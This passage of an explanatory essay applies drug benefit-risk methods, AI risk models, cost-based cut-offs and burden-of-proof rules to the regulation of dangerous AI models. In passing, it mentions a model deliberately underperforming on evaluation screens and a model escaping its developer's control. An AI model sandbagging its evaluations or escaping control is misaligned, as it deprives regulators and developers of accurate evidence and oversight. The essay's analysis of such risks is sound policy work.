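| Patients with serious infections | 23.4 | 5.2% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Potential for other serious harms (experts' judgment, 100 is safest) | 16.0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Patients with a large drop in disease activity | 5.9 | 37% | 33% | 23% |

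The weight on flare-ups covers the whole scale, which the group had set from 0 to 5 flare-ups. That is a far bigger improvement than either dose offered, so the weight looks enormous next to the actual difference of about 0.6 a year. It would therefore be a mistake to read the weights as a list of what the experts cared about.

The group also found that it was counting some patients twice. It had planned to treat improvements of "at least 4 points" and "more than 6 points" on the same disease index as separate effects, but every patient who met the second threshold also met the first. It changed the first effect to an improvement of 4 to 6 points.

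The low dose ranked first with a score of 42, followed by the placebo with 40 and the high dose with 38. Small changes in the weights changed this order. Slightly more weight on allergic reactions put the placebo first. The published scores imply that the high dose would rank first if the weight on potential serious harms fell from 16% to about 12%.

The experts then noticed that the trials had recorded none of these potential harms, and set the weight to zero. This gave the high dose a score of 46 and the low dose 33. (Angelis and Phillips also mention a lead of six points, which doesn't fit their own figures.) The assessors now agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Three months later EMA's medicines committee, which had not seen the model, gave a positive opinion.

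The meeting evidently identified the source of the assessors' disagreement, but it is less clear whether they resolved it properly. The criterion covered tumours, damage to pregnancies and bad interactions with vaccines, some of which could easily be too rare or too slow to appear in a trial. Giving the criterion zero weight treats unobserved harms as unimportant. It would have been cleaner to keep the weight and multiply the harm by an estimate of its probability. EMA did stress the need for a long-term follow-up study, so the concern remained.

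Angelis and Phillips report that experts in such exercises are often willing to give less weight to criteria with poor data. This would be a bad habit when assessing AI risks, because the newest dangers have the poorest data.

The evidence that the method works also comes largely from its advocates. Phillips co-wrote the drug-harm study, and one of the two authors ran the belimumab meeting. Still, the results don't always please whoever pays for the analysis. When the drug company Pfizer compared treatments for overactive bladder this way, two drugs scored worse than the placebo.

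### Why EMA mostly stops at a table

EMA began its benefit-risk project in 2009 to make assessments more consistent, more transparent and easier to audit, according to EMA's *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014). More than 50 experts interviewed at six European agencies disagreed about what "benefit" and "risk" meant, and many confused the size of an effect with the uncertainty about it. The agency therefore separated four things: favourable effects, unfavourable effects, and the uncertainty about each.

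A working group of EMA's medicines committee was already interested in explicit weights. The project then tested quantitative models on five drugs under review. Each test involved four to six experts and took no more than six hours. Pignatti, presenting the results for the agency, said the aim was to switch from "implicit" to "explicit" decision making. He listed two tools: a table of effects, for possible general use, and multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), about which he asked, "In what specific situations?"

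Since 2015, EMA has asked for an *effects table* in applications for new active substances. It lists every effect that matters to the decision, with its unit, the results for the drug and the comparator, and the strength of the evidence. It looks much like the belimumab table without the column of weights, and assessors still weigh the effects in their heads.

EMA saw a role for full models in "complex or marginal cases", including drugs already on the market, where it could add new safety data to the model and see whether the balance of benefits and risks had changed. This is sensible, since a drug with one large benefit and trivial side effects doesn't need a full model. IMI PROTECT's *Analysis*, from a European research consortium that EMA coordinated, adds that quantitative methods need technical expertise and generally take more resources. Companies may submit a model, but EMA doesn't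 require one.

Angelis and Phillips write that EMA's public reports don't explain how the regulators reach their decisions, and that the committee meets in private. They suspect that agencies are sensitive about disclosing value judgments. Such reluctance would be understandable, since published weights could give a rejected company grounds to sue, as FSOC's guidance gave MetLife.

### Why the FDA won't let a score decide

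The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) quantifies less. Congress told it in 2012 to adopt a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks, while leaving the criteria for approval as they were. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) sets out the result, a form with four rows:

- the condition the drug treats
- current treatment options
- the drug's benefits
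- its risks, and how doctors and the agency could manage them

For each row, reviewers write down the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They finish with an overall conclusion in words.

One of the agency's reasons for leaving out a score is that the importance of any consideration depends on the drug. A dangerous side effect may be acceptable in a drug for a fatal disease that has no other treatment, but not in a preventive medicine for healthy people. This is a good argument against a fixed rubric but a weaker one against swing weighting, in which the experts set new weights for each drug.

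FDA also notes that a calculation is only as reliable as its method, data and assumptions, and can't make up for a badly designed trial. In simple cases a description is enough. Where the trade-offs are complex, extra analysis may help, but its output is "typically not useful in isolation". Such analysis can inform FDA's decision but doesn't determine it.

Another reason is that the law requires substantial evidence that a drug works. Neither patients' enthusiasm nor an excellent safety record can make up for missing evidence of effectiveness. An additive model would allow them to, so it could cover only the part of the decision that comes after the drug has met this requirement.

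FDA accepts some quantitative analysis. It used probability distributions to review a home HIV test, and it encourages studies of which trade-offs patients would accept, which in effect ask patients for weights. It also advises companies to specify such analyses in advance. But Citeline's *Benefit-Risk Math*, a trade-press report on a 2019 meeting, reports that a group of large drug companies had pressed the agency for more than a decade to adopt a quantitative formula. FDA adjusted its process but kept its basic approach.

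Angelis and Phillips would like companies to supply their own models for regulators to criticise, much as companies now supply statistics. Regulators could ask for the weights before the trial ends, to stop a company from fitting them to its results. Neither agency lets a score determine its decision, so in practice they differ mainly in how much of their reasoning they express in numbers.

### Two ways to model AI risk

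Drug assessors can concentrate on values because clinical trials have supplied most of the facts, but for AI the facts are also in dispute. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and compares two proposals for estimating the likelihood and size of harm from an AI system.

#### Scenario-based estimation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from specific stories of how harm comes about. Their method has six steps:

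1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at every step, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world with little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark results.
5. Ask experts how much a model with a given result would change each quantity.
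6. Combine the estimates, using thousands of random draws from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the total is.

In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year. An attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 50%, so 10% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is 50 × 4 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $40 million a year. An AI model lets each group make six attempts a year and raises the success rate of the middle step to 60%. Now 15% of attacks succeed, and the expected damage is $90 million a year. The difference of $50 million a year is the model's *uplift*.

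The three success rates are multiplied because an attack needs every step to succeed. A weighted average would be meaningless here, since a model that made two steps certain but left the third impossible would cause no damage.

A model can have tens of quantities, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, and experts may need up to a month of part-time work to make the estimates for one scenario. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models for nine scenarios but asked a panel of nine cybersecurity experts to estimate uplift for only one. They also tried using language models to simulate experts, with one human expert checking for implausible answers.

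When Murray and colleagues gave these simulated experts results from two benchmarks of similar skills, the experts' estimates of uplift differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The simulated experts were also more pessimistic than the human experts about what a model with top benchmark scores could do for attackers. Their consistency doesn't make them accurate, and asking language models how dangerous language models are is somewhat circular.

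Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses and is biased towards kinds of attack that have happened before. Its advantage over words like "significant" is that its predictions can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and damage does not rise, the modellers have to explain why.

#### Bayesian networks for thresholds

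*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a *Bayesian network* to estimate how likely it is that a model has crossed a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and arrows show which facts influence which. Evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others too.

A small network might have two nodes. Assessors think there is a 30% chance that a model writes phishing messages (fraudulent emails that trick people into giving up passwords) as well as an expert. They put the chance of a sharp rise in successful phishing at 60% if it does and 10% if it doesn't, so the overall chance is 25%. If the model then passes a test that 90% of expert-level models and 20% of others would pass, the chance that it is expert-level goes up to 66%, and the chance of a sharp rise to 43%.

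A holistic judgment would move in the same direction, but nobody could check by how much. With a network, a critic who thinks the test is too easy can change the 20% to 50% and see what happens. (The chance of a sharp rise drops to 32%.)

Real networks would need far more nodes, and the probabilities they require multiply quickly. A node that depends on four others, each with three possible states, needs probabilities for 81 combinations. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they struggle to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The phishing network in the Berkeley proposal is an illustration and lacks the probabilities needed to use it.

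The two methods overlap, since Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks to combine their estimates. The main difference is that scenario models produce an amount of harm, which helps in choosing between safeguards, while threshold networks produce the probability that a model belongs in a category. That probability is closer to what the Commission or a company's safety committee has to decide.

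Participants in the workshop expected the field to need several risk models instead of one. Two risk models may give different estimates of annual damage but the same ranking of two safeguards. Participants also warned that a set of scenarios covers only part of the danger, so the total estimated damage may be a lower bound. A lower bound is good enough for choosing between safeguards, but a regulator who has to declare a model safe needs an upper bound.

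### Missing values and unreliable inputs

No calculation determines whether $90 million a year, or a 43% chance of more phishing, is too much. In their proposal for thresholds, Jackson and colleagues say that defining intolerable risk is a "societal, not statistical, challenge". The people exposed to AI-enabled crime mostly did not choose the risk, and companies and governments control it.

An analyst could ask several groups for weights, but averaging their answers may not produce a compromise. In the example of models F and G, suppose security experts put a weight of 0.3 on users and members of the public put 0.6. The experts would designate only F, and the public only G. The average of 0.45 designates only G, which matches the public's choice and goes against the experts' on both models. Somebody still has to decide whose weights count, and an agency that reports only the average hides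 that decision.

EMA's groups took no more than six hours to get weights, and the Commission could hold a similar meeting about Annex XIII. The meeting would produce a provisional set of weights, with ranges, and a list of the disagreements that change a verdict.

Reliable inputs will take longer to obtain. Benchmarks show whether an AI model has an ability, but not how often criminals will use it or how well their targets will defend themselves. Incident reports often don't record whether the attackers used AI. Experts who know both AI and a field such as hacking are scarce, and without data they have little to base their estimates on. The abilities involved also tend to improve together, though most risk models treat them as independent. Ten quantities form 45 pairs, and somebody would need to estimate how the two quantities in each pair are related.

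Nobody can test a whole risk model against catastrophes that have not happened, so the workshop participants suggested testing parts of it. Researchers can give novices a hacking task, let a random half of them use an AI model, and compare the groups' success rates with the risk model's predictions for that step.

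## Setting the cut-off and deciding who bears the doubt

A regulator who learns that an AI model has a 16% chance of being dangerous still has to decide whether that is enough to restrict it. The right cut-off depends on how harmful it would be to restrict a safe model (a *false alarm*) and to leave a dangerous one unrestricted (a *miss*).

### Working out a cut-off from the costs

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Restricting the model is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of pM. Restriction is therefore cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

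p > F / (F + M)

The cut-off depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/21, or just under 5%. If it is three times as bad, the cut-off is 25%.

Doctors have had the same rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer worked out how sure a doctor should be of a diagnosis before treating it. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give this threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. They warn that the formula counts the outcome twice when the outcome also defines the disease, as when doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding the clot that treatment was meant to prevent. An official could make this mistake with "systemic risk", which the AI Act defines partly by harm. Severity would then raise both the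 probability that a model qualifies and the harm of missing it.

The harm attributed to a miss should also be limited to what restriction would have prevented. For recurrent clots, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues divide the harm of the treatment by the share of clots it prevents, so a drug that works half as well is justified only at twice the risk of recurrence. If criminals could switch to an equally capable model from another company, restricting this one would prevent little, and the cut-off should be higher.

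Any cut-off also implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A regulator who requires danger to be more likely than not treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, perhaps without meaning to.

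Some cut-offs contain an unstated judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Proposal of a ranking methodology for plant threats in the EU* sets its cut-off where the sum of the two error rates is lowest, with a false-alarm rate of 19.1% and a miss rate of 9.3%. If only 2% of pests deserve action, one percentage point of false alarms affects 49 times as many pests as one percentage point of misses. Giving the two rates equal weight then implies that one miss is as bad as 49 false alarms.

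People seem to follow the formula only roughly. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave invented cases to 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, and told them when the theory would recommend treatment. As the formula predicts, fewer chose to treat when the benefits were smaller relative to the harms. But a model that also allowed for intuition and regret fitted their choices better.

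### When most alarms are false

Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 AI models and 20 of them are dangerous, so the share of dangerous models, or *base rate*, is 2%. The screen catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, so it flags 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones. Only about 16% of the flagged models are dangerous, even though the screen is fairly accurate, because safe models are so common that a tenth of them far outnumber the dangerous ones.

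The costs determine whether such a screen is worth following. The table counts them in units of one false alarm:

| Policy for the 1,000 models | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the flagged models | 138 | 104 |
| Restrict none | 400 | 60 |
| Restrict all | 980 | 980 |

When a miss is 20 times as bad as a mistaken restriction, following the screen is easily the best policy, even though about five in six restrictions are mistakes. When a miss is 3 times as bad, the regulator does better to ignore the screen and restrict nothing. The two policies are equally good when a miss is 98/18, or about 5.4, times as bad.

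The second switch is at the other extreme, where a miss does more than 441 times as much harm as a false alarm. The screen clears 884 models, two of which are dangerous, so above that ratio restricting every model does less harm than relying on the screen. Anyone who thinks a miss could kill millions of people may well put the ratio above 441, and then even a screen this good would not justify approving any model.

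#### The argument about weeds

Carey Smith, Mark Lonsdale and Jim Fortune made this argument about Australia's plant screening in *When to Ignore Advice* (1999). They estimated that between 0.01% and 17% of introduced plants become weeds, with 2% a likely figure. Across that range, the chance that a plant flagged by a screen like the one above is a weed would rise from less than 0.1% to about 65%. In the original test of the Australian rubric, 286 of the 370 plants were weeds. At that base rate, the chance would be 97%.

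Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, uses the base rate to show that ecologists who call prediction futile and those who report highly accurate screens can both be right. A screen may identify known weeds very well even though most of the new plants it rejects would not have become weeds. Lonsdale also warns that the accuracy figures may be too high. Researchers may leave out plants they know too little about and judge the rest by their growth after introduction, whereas an assessor at the border has to judge from the native range. In the thesis *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, Smith (1999) expected the Australian system to ban far more harmless plants than its designers had thought.

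Australia may still have good reason to use its screen, because a high enough cost for a miss can justify many false alarms. Springborn, Schmidt and Drake (2011) put dollar values into the formula in *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States*. On their higher estimates, banning a harmless plant loses $410,000 in trade, and an invasion costs $9.32 million. An invasive plant brings the same trade benefit, so a miss costs $9.32 million minus $410,000, and the cut-off is $410,000 / $9.32 million, or about 4%.

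Springborn and colleagues estimate that their screen would gain $140,000 for every species assessed, even though it caught only 59% of weeds and wrongly flagged 23% of other plants. They seem to assume that about 4.5% of proposed plants would become weeds, in which case only about one banned plant in nine would be a weed. On the same assumption, the screen would stop paying for itself if an average invasion cost less than about $3.8 million. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimate of losses, which they want to see improved.

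Hulme is less optimistic. He finds that screens are usually too inaccurate for such low base rates, even after counting costs and benefits. He would put more effort into finding new weeds early, which is often feasible because many take a long time to spread. But he also co-wrote *Weed Risk Assessments Are an Effective Component of Invasion Risk Management* with Gordon, Flory and colleagues, which defends screening against a separate 2015 critique.

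Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous AI models, but a regulator can raise it among the models it screens by choosing them selectively. If 10% of the models near the frontier are dangerous and the regulator screens only those near the frontier, half of the models that the 90% screen flags will be dangerous, instead of 16%. This is a good reason to use training compute to decide which models to screen, even though compute is a poor measure of danger.

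### Who has to prove what

The formula needs a probability, and somebody has to gather the evidence for it. Three common rules differ in who does the work and in what happens if the tests are poor:

| Rule | Who gathers the evidence | Result of missing or poor tests |
|---|---|---|
| The firm may rebut a presumption of danger | The regulator establishes a simple fact, and the firm does the rest | Restriction |
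| The regulator must prove danger | The regulator, or evaluators it relies on | No restriction |
| Someone must act unless danger can be ruled out | Usually the firm | Restriction, even without the simple fact |

#### A presumption the firm may rebut

The AI Act's presumption at 10^25 operations is of this kind, as is one in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on large "gatekeeper" platforms. Judges have already ruled on the Digital Markets Act presumption. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, met that Act's size thresholds but argued that it was not a gatekeeper. The General Court (2024) records the Commission's finding that ByteDance's arguments were not substantiated enough "manifestly to call into question" the presumption.

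ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China and that its low turnover in the EU showed it had little impact there. The judges rejected this, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's little piece of heaven*, a legal commentary, explains that a company must cast doubt on the presumption with "a high degree of plausibility". ByteDance appealed, arguing that this standard would make rebuttal excessively difficult, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket, everyone looks small*.

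If judges read the AI Act the same way, a model above the compute threshold will stay in the class unless its developer submits strong evidence that it doesn't belong there. That gives developers a reason to test their models, but also a reason to submit only the favourable results, so the regulator still needs people who can spot what is missing.

#### A regulator's duty to prove danger

In October 2026, Politico published a draft US bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.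 A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

The reported terms define the size of the harm in numbers but describe its probability only as "foreseeable" and "imminent". If "imminent" means more likely than not, the government could not block a model with a 16% chance of causing a disaster. Under the cost formula, it would restrict that model whenever a miss was more than about 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

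Independent evaluators would gather the evidence and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Whenever the government must prove that a model is dangerous, weak tests help the developer, because the government has no case without evidence. A developer that investigates its own model thoroughly may also produce evidence the government can use against it.

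Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised changes. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make blocking a model legally harder than it is now. But one argument for a high bar for blocking models is that a government that can block them on suspicion could use that power against companies it dislikes.

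Senators have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The company could then challenge the decision in federal court, but it would presumably have to keep the model off the market in the meantime, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would stay available until the government won.

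#### A duty to act when nobody can rule danger out

OpenAI followed this rule in August 2026, when it tightened security around GPT-6 Astra before it had finished assessing the model. A temporary precaution does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. If a few weeks of extra security do 1/200 as much harm as leaving a dangerous model exposed for those weeks, the cut-off for acting is about a 0.5% chance that the model is dangerous. A company can therefore be right to take temporary precautions at once but wait for better evidence before restricting a model permanently.

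If the rule is taken literally, though, nobody can ever rule danger out. Even in the hypothetical example, two of the 884 models that the screen cleared were dangerous. The rule needs a numerical cut-off or a list of tests that would settle the question. Otherwise, whoever applies it can stop testing whenever it is convenient. When automated tests could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold, Anthropic settled the question mainly by asking 16 of its staff.

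Some biologists favour a similar rule for foreign species, with a "safe list" of those that importers may trade. *Considerations for developing and implementing a safe list for alien taxa* recommends keeping harmful species off the list even if that excludes some safe ones, since listing a species will probably increase trade in it.

Caution can also cause harm. *Using problem formulation for fit‐for‐purpose pre‐market environmental risk assessments of regulated stressors* discusses organisms released to control weeds. Many of those released decades ago still work safely but would not pass today's rules, and leaving an invasive weed alone is risky too. Similarly, an AI model that finds software flaws could help defenders fix them, so a false alarm can do much more harm than reducing the developer's sales.

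### Middle bands and conditional approval

A regulator who is unsure can also ask for more evidence, as Australia does when it sends a plant for further evaluation. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives a simple medical rule for when this is worthwhile: a further test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what the doctor does.

If the regulator sends the 116 flagged AI models to a second screen that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous models and 10 of the 98 safe ones. The chance of danger is then 62% for the models it flags and 2% for those it clears. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 5%, which lies between these figures, so the second screen can change the decision. It reduces the total harm for this group from the equivalent of 98 false alarms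 to about 46, so it is worth using if the burden of screening each model is less than about 0.45 of a false alarm.

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1%. The regulator would then restrict even the models that the second screen cleared, so there would be no point in running it. There would also be no point if the second screen repeated the first one's mistakes, which could happen if a model deliberately underperformed on both.

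A middle band can also make a screen look better than it is if the accuracy calculation leaves out the cases in that band, which are the harder ones to decide. *The Development of a Plant Risk Evaluation (PRE) Tool* measures how much more likely its questionnaire is to reject an invasive plant than a harmless one. The ratio is 5.84 if the calculation includes plants that need further evaluation. Without them it is infinite, because the tool rejected no harmless plants outright.

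Conditional approval is another alternative to a yes or no. A developer might release a model only to vetted users, or to a small group at first, and widen access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose these conditions cause a quarter of the loss that full restriction would when the model is safe, and prevent 90% of the harm when it is dangerous. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, conditional approval has the lowest expected loss for any model whose chance of being dangerous is between about 1.4% and 27%. The flagged models, at 16%, fall within that range, but a regulator with only two options would have had to restrict them fully.

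Conditions on an approval are much less useful if nobody can withdraw it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order could stop a model that runs on the company's own computers, but not copies that people have already downloaded.

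The main danger of a middle band is that cases never leave it. An official who asks for more evidence avoids blame for either mistake, while the burden of waiting falls on someone else. For a plant at the border, it falls on the importer. For an AI model below the EU's compute threshold, it falls on the public, because the model stays on the market without the extra duties until the Commission designates it. FSOC took more than a year to designate MetLife after the final stage of review began, and an AI model could become obsolete in that time.

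Smith recommended abolishing Australia's "evaluate further" outcome, leaving only accept and reject. A less drastic remedy would be to state what evidence would settle the case, set a deadline, and decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes. Approval by default would let a developer win by stalling, while restriction by default would give the developer a reason to supply the evidence but the regulator little reason to read it. For a model that might be very dangerous, a temporary restriction seems the better default, as long as the regulator has to renew it publicly and give reasons each time.
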